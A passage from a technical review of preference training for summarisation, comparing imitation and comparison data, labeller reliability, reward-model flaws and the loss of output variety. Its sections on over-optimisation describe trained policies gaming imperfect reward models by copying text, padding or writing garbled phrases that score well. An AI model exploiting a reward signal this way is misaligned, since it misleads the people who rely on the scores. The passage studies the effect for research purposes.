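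$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.545.$$

A preference-trained policy that writes D only 0.6 per cent of the time wins about as often, at 54 per cent. Both models avoid a mistake that few of the writers make. Avoiding such mistakes may have helped T5 score 5.92 on news, where its references scored 5.54. But if most writers made the same mistake, a model that always chose the most probable summary would repeat it every time, while labellers could still reject it.

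The example also shows that a high win rate depends partly on weak references. If 90 per cent of the human summaries were valid and equally good, even a perfect model would win only about 55 per cent of the time. A win rate of 70 per cent suggests that labellers saw faults in many of the Reddit references.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, compared the two kinds of data more systematically. They set totals of between 100 and 20,000 training examples and, within each total, varied the share that were references rather than comparisons. They trained each model, such as Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, first on the references and then, using DPO, on the comparisons. For summarisation, they used the Reddit references and Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, and GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against the references for 500 posts.

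References alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 training examples, but with more, the best mixtures consisted mostly of comparisons. A model trained on 1,250 Reddit references and 3,750 comparisons did as well as one trained on 15,000 references and 5,000 comparisons. Without any references, small models learned little from DPO, but larger ones learned to summarise given enough comparisons.

This makes the amount of data equal, but the references are still the posters' own summaries, so we can't tell from this experiment how well training on carefully written ones would have worked. In a parallel test on school mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the worked answers used as references, and even the best mixture was only modestly better than references alone. That may be because the references were better, or because a mathematics problem has one correct answer, which makes preferences less useful.

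Equal numbers of written examples and comparisons can also differ in cost. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates from other projects of $0.50 to $1 for a person to write an example and $0.67 to compare two outputs. When they varied the relative costs, comparisons were usually better value once a model had some references, but they tested this only on mathematics and instruction following. Judging summaries carefully can cost far more. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that spent over $30,000 on detailed human feedback for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each.

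### Better summaries to imitate

If poor references explain most of the gap, supervised fine-tuning on better ones should close it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried this with only 100 Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback, summarised each post. The researchers wrote down what was wrong with each summary, and InstructGPT produced 20 revisions. A program chose the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, and the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

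For the bridge item, the feedback on D might be "The closure lasts eight weeks, not eight months." A comparison between A and D would show only that A is better, and the model would have to infer why.

On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred summaries to the human references at these rates:

| Model | Win rate against the references |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries | 44% |
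| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the chosen revisions | 51% |

A hundred good targets were therefore enough for a supervised model to match the Reddit references. It is unclear whether the feedback made the difference, because the last two figures each have a standard error of five points. In a direct comparison, the model trained on revisions beat the one trained on first summaries 57 per cent of the time, which could also be due to chance. The method still relies on preferences, since people judged the first summaries and a program selected among the revisions, but it uses those judgments to produce better text for the model to copy.

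Liu and colleagues compare imitation and ranking more directly in their experiments with BART, because GPT-4 wrote reference summaries for one version of the model and ranked candidate summaries for another. They kept the cost of using GPT-4 about the same for both.

The researchers themselves then compared the models' summaries of 50 articles. They preferred the ranking-trained model's summary for 33 articles and the imitating model's for 11, with six ties. So at equal cost, training BART on GPT-4's judgments produced better summaries than training it on GPT-4's summaries.

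However, any two of the researchers comparing the summaries made the same choice only 55 per cent of the time. When crowdworkers compared each model with GPT-3.5 on 100 articles, the two models did about equally well, with the imitating model winning or tying 41 times and the ranking-trained model 39 times. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to pairs in which both summaries were good, as one would expect when a text has many valid summaries.

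Better references had made a much larger difference. In the researchers' comparisons with GPT-3.5 on 50 articles, BART won or tied on only 2 when trained on the original highlights, but on 18 when trained on GPT-4's summaries.

Another experiment used no judge. The researchers collected about 280,000 summaries from Llama 2, an open model, and trained one BART model to imitate them. They trained a second on the same summaries with an additional ranking loss, which favoured candidates whose content was closer to Llama 2's summary. The model trained only to imitate won or tied against GPT-3.5 for 18 articles, and the ranking-trained model did so for 25. In a direct comparison, the ranking-trained model won 28 to 19, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

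### One set of judgments, two ways to use it

Song and colleagues made the closest comparison of imitation and preference training from the same feedback. They had 13 models, ranging from BART to GPT-4 Turbo, summarise each of 14,000 texts, including news, medical papers, government reports and meetings. Llama 3 70B then checked each summary sentence by sentence. It scored faithfulness as the share of sentences that were true to the text, completeness as the share of key facts included, and conciseness as the share of sentences that conveyed a key fact.

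The researchers then trained the smaller Llama 3 8B in different ways. They trained one version to imitate the highest-scoring summary of each text. They trained another with DPO on 92,000 pairs of summaries, in which the preferred summary averaged at least 80 per cent and the rejected one scored at least 20 points lower. They trained a third to imitate the datasets' own reference summaries, without using the scores. The last column of the table is the average of the other three.

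| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 63.2 |
| SFT on the datasets' references | 77.4 | 49.6 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| SFT on the best of 13 summaries | 89.4 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| DPO, 13,000 pairs | 91.4 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 70.7 |
| DPO, 92,000 pairs | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 73.5 |

Training the model to imitate the datasets' references made it less faithful and complete, but more concise. Training it to imitate the best summaries gave about 40 per cent of the improvement from DPO. DPO had far more text to learn from, but this explains only part of its lead, because it still did better when trained on 13,000 pairs, about as many as there were texts.

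The supervised versions also copied more from the text, while DPO left the amount of copying almost unchanged. Song and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning shows the model only one summary per text. The difference could also arise because DPO penalises moving away from the starting model and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

The same kind of program supplied the training scores and the test scores, which gave DPO an advantage, but DPO still led when GPT-4o did the scoring. In a human evaluation covering 70 texts, the DPO model averaged 87.9, compared with 77.4 for the untrained model and 80.1 for the much larger Llama 3 70B. The human evaluation left out the supervised versions, so people have not confirmed the most important comparison here, between DPO and supervised training.

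The automatic test also depends on single references, because it takes its key facts from them. If A were the reference for the bridge item, the key facts would be the closure, the date, the duration and the repairs. B would count as faithful but half complete, because it mentions only the closure and the date. Its information about the buses would not add to its score.

The quality of the judge mattered as much as the method. When Llama 3 8B judged the summaries by giving each a single overall score, the average after DPO was 62.8, slightly below that of the untrained model. Single scores from Llama 3 70B raised it to 66.2, and detailed scores from the same judge produced the 73.5 in the table. The single scores nearly always favoured summaries from recent models over those from older ones, so the model learned little from the pairs about what made a particular summary good.

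### Where the improvement comes from

A supervised model can often write a better summary than the one to which it gives the highest probability. Stiennon and colleagues sampled pairs of summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and asked labellers to choose between them. The labellers chose the summary to which the model gave the higher probability only 54 per cent of the time. The reward model agreed with a labeller 70 per cent of the time, about as often as another labeller did.

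This helps to explain why best-of-16 beat reinforcement learning with the same reward model in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, even though it didn't train the supervised model any further. Much of the improvement on Reddit must therefore come from the information in the comparisons rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The method of scoring samples also matters. When Stiennon and colleagues selected among samples by ROUGE instead of the reward model, quality stopped rising sooner and at a much lower level.

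Better references seem to account for most of the gain in a model that has learned from bad ones, and for less of it in a model that is already competent. BART had learned to summarise from the flawed highlights. Replacing them raised its count from 2 articles out of 50 to 18, and the ranking loss in the Llama 2 experiment raised it further, to 25. Llama 3 8B could already write good summaries before Song and colleagues trained it. Imitating the best available summaries raised its average by 4 points, and DPO raised it by 10.

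The remaining 6 points are the best available estimate of what the losing summaries contribute. Such a contribution is also consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on only the winning Reddit summaries hardly helped. But DPO differs from imitation in other ways that could also contribute. It can learn from several good summaries of one text, and it limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Training a supervised model on every high-scoring summary, not just the best, would help separate these effects, but Song and colleagues did not do this.

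Losing summaries do not always help. Song and colleagues also tried an existing set of about 5,000 clinical pairs, in which a language model had altered good summaries to create the losing ones. DPO on these pairs lowered the average to 62.4, whereas DPO on 5,000 of their own pairs raised it to 70.2, so the number of pairs cannot explain the difference. The altered summaries may have contained unrealistic mistakes, or the clinical texts may have been too different from the test texts.

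Training on the model's own outputs is a separate source of improvement, but it isn't necessary. The 10-point gain that Song and colleagues got from training Llama 3 8B with DPO came entirely from summaries written by 13 other models. The evidence that a model's own outputs help comes mainly from Tang and colleagues, whose online policies wrote better responses than their offline ones. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey that discusses this work, the offline policies were nevertheless better at telling which of two responses people would prefer.

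*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) attributes such results to tasks in which checking an answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model may need only a simple rule, such as that a duration in the summary must match the one in the text. Online training can then apply the rule to whatever the policy writes, including mistakes that no stored pair contains. An offline policy has to learn to write well directly from the pairs.

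The advantage disappears if the model judging the summaries is poor. Song and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, which uses the model's own summaries throughout, and its average score fell to 61.9, below that of the untrained model. They blame the reward model, which was also based on Llama 3 8B and had to reduce three detailed scores to one. DPO avoided that step by learning directly from Llama 3 70B's judgments.

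## What do choices between summaries fail to catch?

A labeller can pick the worse of two summaries, and a reward model can learn the wrong pattern even from a good choice. Training then makes the policy produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. A summary can therefore win comparisons and still have faults that the comparisons missed.

### Labellers reward what is easy to check

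In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried preference training on news articles and on Reddit posts from the unfiltered collection. Labellers picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers used about 60,000 of these choices to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Labellers then preferred the trained model's summaries to the references 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on CNN/DailyMail.

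The model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the text 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. Its copying was selective, since it repeated the first three words of 28 per cent of all posts but of only 0.2 per cent of posts that opened with "hi" or something similar. However, GPT-2 had already skipped such openings before this training. Labellers also slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences.

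Copying keeps a summary accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's summaries from each dataset. On Reddit, 26 contained only supported statements, and on news 29 did, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers doubted that these instructions explained why labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written references by such a large margin. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copied text, because that is quick. A labeller can see at a glance that "Hill Road bridge closes on 3 March for eight weeks of repairs" matches the bridge item, but to check B they have to decide whether the item supports the word "because".

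The researchers agreed with one another about the best of four summaries roughly 60 per cent of the time, but they agreed with the labellers less than half the time. They noticed this too late, because new choices went into training continuously, so a careless labeller's work could reach the reward model before anyone checked its quality.

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, changed the procedure. They collected comparisons in large batches, which left time for checks. New labellers practised on a shared set of comparisons, and the researchers explained their own choices for some of these. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls. The researchers paid them by the hour and dismissed the least reliable. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 per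 cent.

The new models also copied much less, but better labelling may not be the main reason. Stiennon and colleagues also started from a model fine-tuned on references. When Ziegler and colleagues did the same with the old labelling, whole-sentence copying fell to 6 per cent on Reddit and 30 per cent on news. However, only 11 of that model's 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate.

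Trained labellers sometimes prefer a summary that contains an error. Stiennon and colleagues picked out a hard case, a post about a woman whose mother had left her and who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which is not in the post. The other was accurate but left out most of her situation. Four of seven labellers chose the inaccurate one. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but nothing in the reward model's training data shows that they chose the summary despite its error.

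### What the reward model gets wrong

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models by asking labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 per cent of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, the figures were much further apart, at 62.6 per cent for the model and 76.4 per cent for people. An appendix gives slightly different figures for these edits (66.0 and 76.2 per cent), and nearly equal ones for edits that lengthened the summary (89.2 and 88.6 per cent).

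The model may have exaggerated a habit of the labellers. Given two summaries from the larger supervised model, labellers chose the longer one 57 per cent of the time and the reward model chose it 60 per cent of the time. Length is a useful clue to coverage, but it misleads when the extra words add nothing. (On the smaller supervised model's summaries, both figures were 54 per cent.)

Other tests had mixed results. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. But in 42 per cent of cases, it scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once. The smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to summaries that ended with "What should I do?", even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Most of the training posts asked for advice, so the question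 had probably been a sign of a good summary.

Some small factual corrections also lowered the reward. One summary described a friend smashing the poster's phone and ended "now I lost a good friend". A labeller changed the last word to "phone", and the reward fell by 0.64. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that only 35 per cent of labellers would be predicted to prefer the correction.

Choosing the better of two summaries also gets harder as summaries improve. The reward model agreed with labellers about 70 per cent of the time on pairs from the supervised model, but only 62 per cent of the time on pairs from the preference-trained one. Labellers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time on those later pairs. ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from 57 per cent to 50 per cent, the level of chance.

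### Optimising too far

Training can turn a small scoring error into a common fault. Suppose a model writes summary A 49 per cent of the time and a padded version that ends "so please take note" 1 per cent of the time. The reward model mistakenly scores the padded version 0.2 higher. Under the formula for the best policy, the padded version's frequency relative to A is multiplied by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, A is still 40 times as common. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the factor is 55 and the padded version becomes more common than A. Real training stops short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction.

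To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of theirs with progressively weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers judged them worse while the reward model predicted further gains, an effect called over-optimisation. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

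The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the main policies. Its summary of a complaint about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The policy used much the same phrases for posts about gymnastics and unemployment, though a reader could still make out the gist of each.

Over-optimisation also happens with ROUGE. In Stiennon and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, which went up to 2,048 candidates, quality seemed to decline much faster after its peak when they selected summaries by ROUGE than by a reward model.

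Precise curves need more human judgments than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against those. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The score is back to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Under this formula, a policy can go well past the peak before it becomes worse than the model it started from.

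In the same experiments, a KL penalty, which limits how far a policy moves from its starting point, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with one to seven billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using DPO and two similar losses. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the references. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the penalty on this movement was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest hardly deteriorated at all with IPO, the loss that Tang and colleagues had used. The 2022 formula fitted these results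 well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the exact shape of the rise and fall is less certain than the pattern itself.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length during training, but the summaries still got worse after a certain point, possibly more than without the correction. Training therefore amplifies other faults besides length, though length accounted for more of the implicit reward in smaller models than in larger ones.

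Not every imperfect reward model makes summary quality rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of one that adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks summaries perfectly, so best-of-N can safely use any number of candidates. The effect of a reward model's errors depends on whether they favour the kinds of summary that optimisation makes more common.

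More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true quality:

$$\text{improvement} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ measures how much responses vary in quality, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the average. If every response were relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise this limit by only about 40 per cent.

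Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges, and found a close fit. Their prompts covered code, mathematics and other topics, so the result may not apply exactly to summaries. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback also slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

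### Can automatic checks catch factual errors?

A fluent summary with a small factual error can easily win a comparison. One response is to pick the winner and loser of each pair by accuracy alone, without asking people which summary they prefer.

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, built preference pairs without checking any facts. For each text, their model wrote one summary with beam search and another by random sampling. They always labelled the beam-search summary as preferred, because earlier work had found such summaries more faithful on average. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

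The main measure of faithfulness was AlignScore, which automatically scores how well the source text supports a summary. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the average score on Reddit rose from 89.2 to 91.6. Training with DPO on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons gave 88.1, and a PPO model trained on the same comparisons scored 83.1. Some other gains were tiny, such as 0.4 points for Llama 2 on Reddit.

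People then compared the new model's summaries with the DPO model's on 100 posts, and chose the new model's 51 times. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because Choi and colleagues had selected 50 posts where AlignScore favoured the new model and 50 where it favoured the DPO model. The test is better evidence about AlignScore, which matched people's choices on 69 of the 100 posts. On a much larger set of posts, GPT-3.5 chose the DPO model's summaries slightly more often when both models used beam search.

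The bridge item shows the weakness of these labels. Suppose beam search returns A, and random sampling returns all four summaries as often as the human writers do. Of the losing summaries that differ from A, four in five will be B or C, which are true, but the model learns to avoid them along with D.

The labels are even less reliable when the two summaries are similar. Choi and colleagues replaced the random sample with a summary made by always picking the most probable next token. GPT-J's AlignScore fell to 52, and its summaries shared almost no words with the references. Repeating the original method for three rounds instead made the model copy more and more of the text, and in one example its summary was nearly identical to the post's title. Faithfulness improved because of this copying, much as it did in the 2019 experiment.

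Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, checked each pair instead. They deliberately used similar summaries, so a pair might differ as little as A and D do. Two automatic metrics scored both summaries against the text, one for similarity in meaning and the other for whether the text implied what the summary said. The researchers kept a pair only if both metrics gave the same summary the higher score. This removed 27 to 37 per cent of the pairs, and they trained on the rest with DPO.

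The table gives average AlignScores. The human-preference column is for models trained by reinforcement learning on people's overall choices between summaries. These choices were available only for Reddit.

| Model | XSum: start | XSum: agreed pairs | Reddit: start | Reddit: human preferences | Reddit: agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
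| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7B) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | – | 90.9 |

The older models improved most. Training on human preferences lowered the automatic score in all three cases, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had rated preference-trained summaries as more accurate than supervised ones. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and training runs were different and an automatic score may penalise a paraphrase that a person would accept.

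The labels seem to matter more than the similarity of the pairs. For BART on XSum, Ye and colleagues used the same kinds of similar summaries that had ruined Choi and colleagues' model. The AlignScore was 36 when the beam search summary was always labelled as the better one, and 86 when the labels came from the two metrics.

Agreement between two metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. If each metric is right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5 per cent of pairs and are right about 90 per cent of those. In practice, dropping the pairs on which the metrics disagreed lowered the AlignScore in 5 of 16 settings, though it was already above 94 in 4 of those 5.

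A faithful summary can also be less useful. ChatGPT preferred the overall quality of the starting model's summaries to that of the newly trained model's in seven of eight cases. It also preferred summaries from models trained on human preferences to those from the newly trained models. Its explanations suggested that the newly trained models' summaries left out details. A model can easily avoid getting a detail wrong by omitting it, and metrics that only check whether the source text supports the summary will not penalise the omission.

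### When the judge cannot read the whole text

All these checks assume that a person or program can compare the summary with the text. For a book, this would take a labeller many hours. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that having labellers read whole books would make each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

A program split each book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries into groups, the model summarised each group, and this repeated until one summary covered the book. At every stage, labellers judged a summary only against its immediate input, which at the higher stages was itself a set of summaries. If a lower-level summary wrongly said that the Hill Road bridge was closing for eight months instead of eight weeks, a labeller at the next stage would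 accept "eight months" and mark "eight weeks" as an error.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they scored well below the human summaries. Many of the whole-book summaries read like lists of events, and they scored lower than the summaries at any single stage because errors built up from one stage to the next.

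Some errors came from dividing the book into sections. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's "hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model, which was given only the passage, wrote "her hand in marriage". A labeller with the same passage could easily have accepted this. Signs of growing love or resentment may also be too minor to include in any one section's summary, so a major theme can disappear before the final stage.

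Wu and colleagues also came close to making the comparison that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. The same trained labellers wrote reference summaries of short book sections and compared models' summaries of them. A model trained on 5,000 references and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 references. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 references. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as references. The advantage of preference training over imitation therefore isn't entirely due to poor references, at least once a model has learned from enough good ones.

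Keeping the intermediate summaries makes some errors easier to find. A reader who doubts the proposal of marriage can trace it back through the stages to the original passage and read the pages around it. An omission is harder to catch, because the reader can't tell from the final summary where to look.

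## Does preference training keep the variety of valid summaries?

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the best policy under a KL penalty as the starting policy tilted exponentially by the reward. In theory, this policy keeps equally good summaries in their original proportions, but in practice trained models write much more uniform summaries than the models they started from.

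One reason is that exact ties are rare. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, and A to C, 52.5 per cent of the time, perhaps because A reads a little more smoothly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is higher by log(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1. The formula for the best policy divides this gap by $\beta$ before taking the exponential. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the odds of A against B or C grow by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the probability of A rises from 50 to about 90 per cent.

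| Policy | A | B | C | D (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 57.7% | 26.1% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 60.4% | 24.7% | 14.8% | 0.02% |
| Best policy, β = 0.05 | 90.2% | 6.1% | 3.7% | practically 0 |
| Best policy, β = 0.01 | over 99.9% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The gap may not reflect a real preference. Reliably distinguishing a 52.5 per cent preference from an even split would take about 1,600 comparisons of the same two summaries. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one, so a reward model can easily be wrong by 0.1.

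*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that the best policy weights each output by the share of people who prefer it, raised to the power $1/\beta$. If 80 per cent of people prefer one of two outputs that were equally likely at the start, a policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 will write it 99.9999 per cent of the time. Published values of $\beta$ typically lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so a faint preference for one of two synonyms could lead the model to use it nearly every time.

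### How much variety do trained models lose?

Kirk and colleagues measured the loss on Reddit TL;DR. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from their supervised model and from their preference-trained one, picking tokens according to the models' own probabilities. They then used three measures of variety:

- A word-level measure counts the distinct words and sequences of up to five words in the 16 summaries, with a correction for length.
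- A meaning-level measure converts each summary into a vector and averages how far the vectors point in different directions.
- An entailment measure uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set of summaries scores higher if it has more contradictions and fewer implications.

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced variety in words and meaning, but made no meaningful difference to the entailment measure. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the models are similarly diverse in a logical sense, but this measure is hard to interpret for summaries. Summaries A, B and C are consistent with one another, but D contradicts A because D is false. Contradictions between summaries of the same text are usually a sign of error, so a high score would not be desirable.

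They also tested variety across posts, using one summary of each. The preference-trained model's summaries were slightly more alike than the supervised model's. Best-of-16, which used the same reward model, produced summaries at least as varied in words and meaning as the supervised model's, so the reward model alone does not explain the uniformity across posts. However, best-of-16 also stays fairly close to the supervised model, so the difference could come from the training method, the amount of optimisation, or both.

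Other models show the same narrowing. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four models with one to seven billion parameters on Reddit TL;DR and sampled ten summaries per post. For the largest, Gemma 7B, the share of distinct word sequences fell from 36 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 12 per cent after reinforcement learning. That measure penalises longer summaries, and a version that corrects for length fell less, from 0.83 to 0.66.

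Some of the lost variety is mistakes. Two summaries drawn from the human writers' distribution for the bridge item differ 66 per cent of the time. Removing D and keeping the proportions of A, B and C lowers this to 59 per cent, and readers lose nothing. When A makes up 90 per cent of summaries, two summaries differ only 18 per cent of the time, and most of that further drop comes from losing valid summaries.

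### Why a stronger penalty may not help

Kirk and colleagues trained policies with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, the values in the table above. Higher penalties gave less varied summaries and generally lower win rates, although the formula predicts that raising $\beta$ should increase variety.

When Sun and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075 for Gemma 2B, variety increased and the reward fell, as expected. They tested a much narrower range than Kirk and colleagues did, and on a different model. Strong penalties may have made Kirk and colleagues' training go badly, which would explain why quality fell along with variety. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, found that a $\beta$ of 1 penalises every change to the policy uniformly, whether or not the change is useful.

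At the usual low values of $\beta$, the penalty does little to protect variety. A policy that drops valid outputs writes the remaining ones more often, but the penalty for this is small. If A, B and C have equal rewards and $\beta$ is 0.05, always writing A scores only 0.03 less than keeping all three in their original proportions, while writing D instead of a valid summary lowers the score by 3. *ARMOR* therefore slightly overstates the point when it says that the penalty applies to writing what the starting model rarely wrote, but not to dropping valid outputs.

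The route that training takes also matters, because real training stops well short of the best policy. Consider the simplest form of reinforcement learning on the four bridge summaries, with no penalty and equal rewards for A, B and C. Each step changes a summary's raw score in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The average starts at −0.3, so A's score rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, B's by 0.075 and C's by 0.045, all multiplied by the learning rate. A gains on B only because the policy writes A more often and so reinforces it more often. By the time D has fallen to 0.6 per cent, A is at 75 per cent, B at 16 and C at 8. The best policy for $\beta$ = 1 with the same rewards has 55, 28 and 17. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the original proportions, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small.

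*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to maximising the average reward, and argues that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the output's current probability, so that common outputs no longer have an advantage.

A model may also be unable to represent the ideal mix. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with very small models that choose each token based only on the one before. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6 per cent of the time, but their total variation distance from the ideal distribution was 0.70. A policy of the same kind could have got within 0.36. The trained policies achieved this validity by giving up most of the variety. Large language models are far more flexible, so the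 effect may be much weaker in them.

Finally, keeping the starting proportions does not guarantee much variety, since good summaries that were rare at the start stay rare. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that under common settings, including low penalties and equal rewards, the distribution that training aims for is concentrated on few outputs. Their alternative, MARA, is designed to make all high-reward outputs equally likely instead of keeping their original proportions.

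### Do people prefer typical text?

The small gap between A and its rivals may have a systematic cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge statements true when they are easy to process.

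Their model splits the reward into a text's real usefulness and a bonus for typicality, measured by the log-probability that a pretrained model gives the text:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

They also include a noise term that is the same for every output to a given prompt, and so has no effect on the best policy. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

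$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent on the starting probability is above 1, so common outputs become more common even when all the valid ones are equally useful. With an exponent of 2, training squares the starting probabilities and then rescales them. With D removed because it is false, A, B and C go from 50, 25 and 15 per cent to about 75, 19 and 7 per cent.

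To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

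These estimates can't be used directly in the exponent, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a summary of twelve tokens, the estimate of 0.57 must be divided by twelve, which gives about 0.05. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the exponent is then about 2, as in the bridge calculation, and it would be lower for longer texts. Some of the apparent bias could also be a reasonable preference for clearer writing, since equally correct texts can differ in quality.

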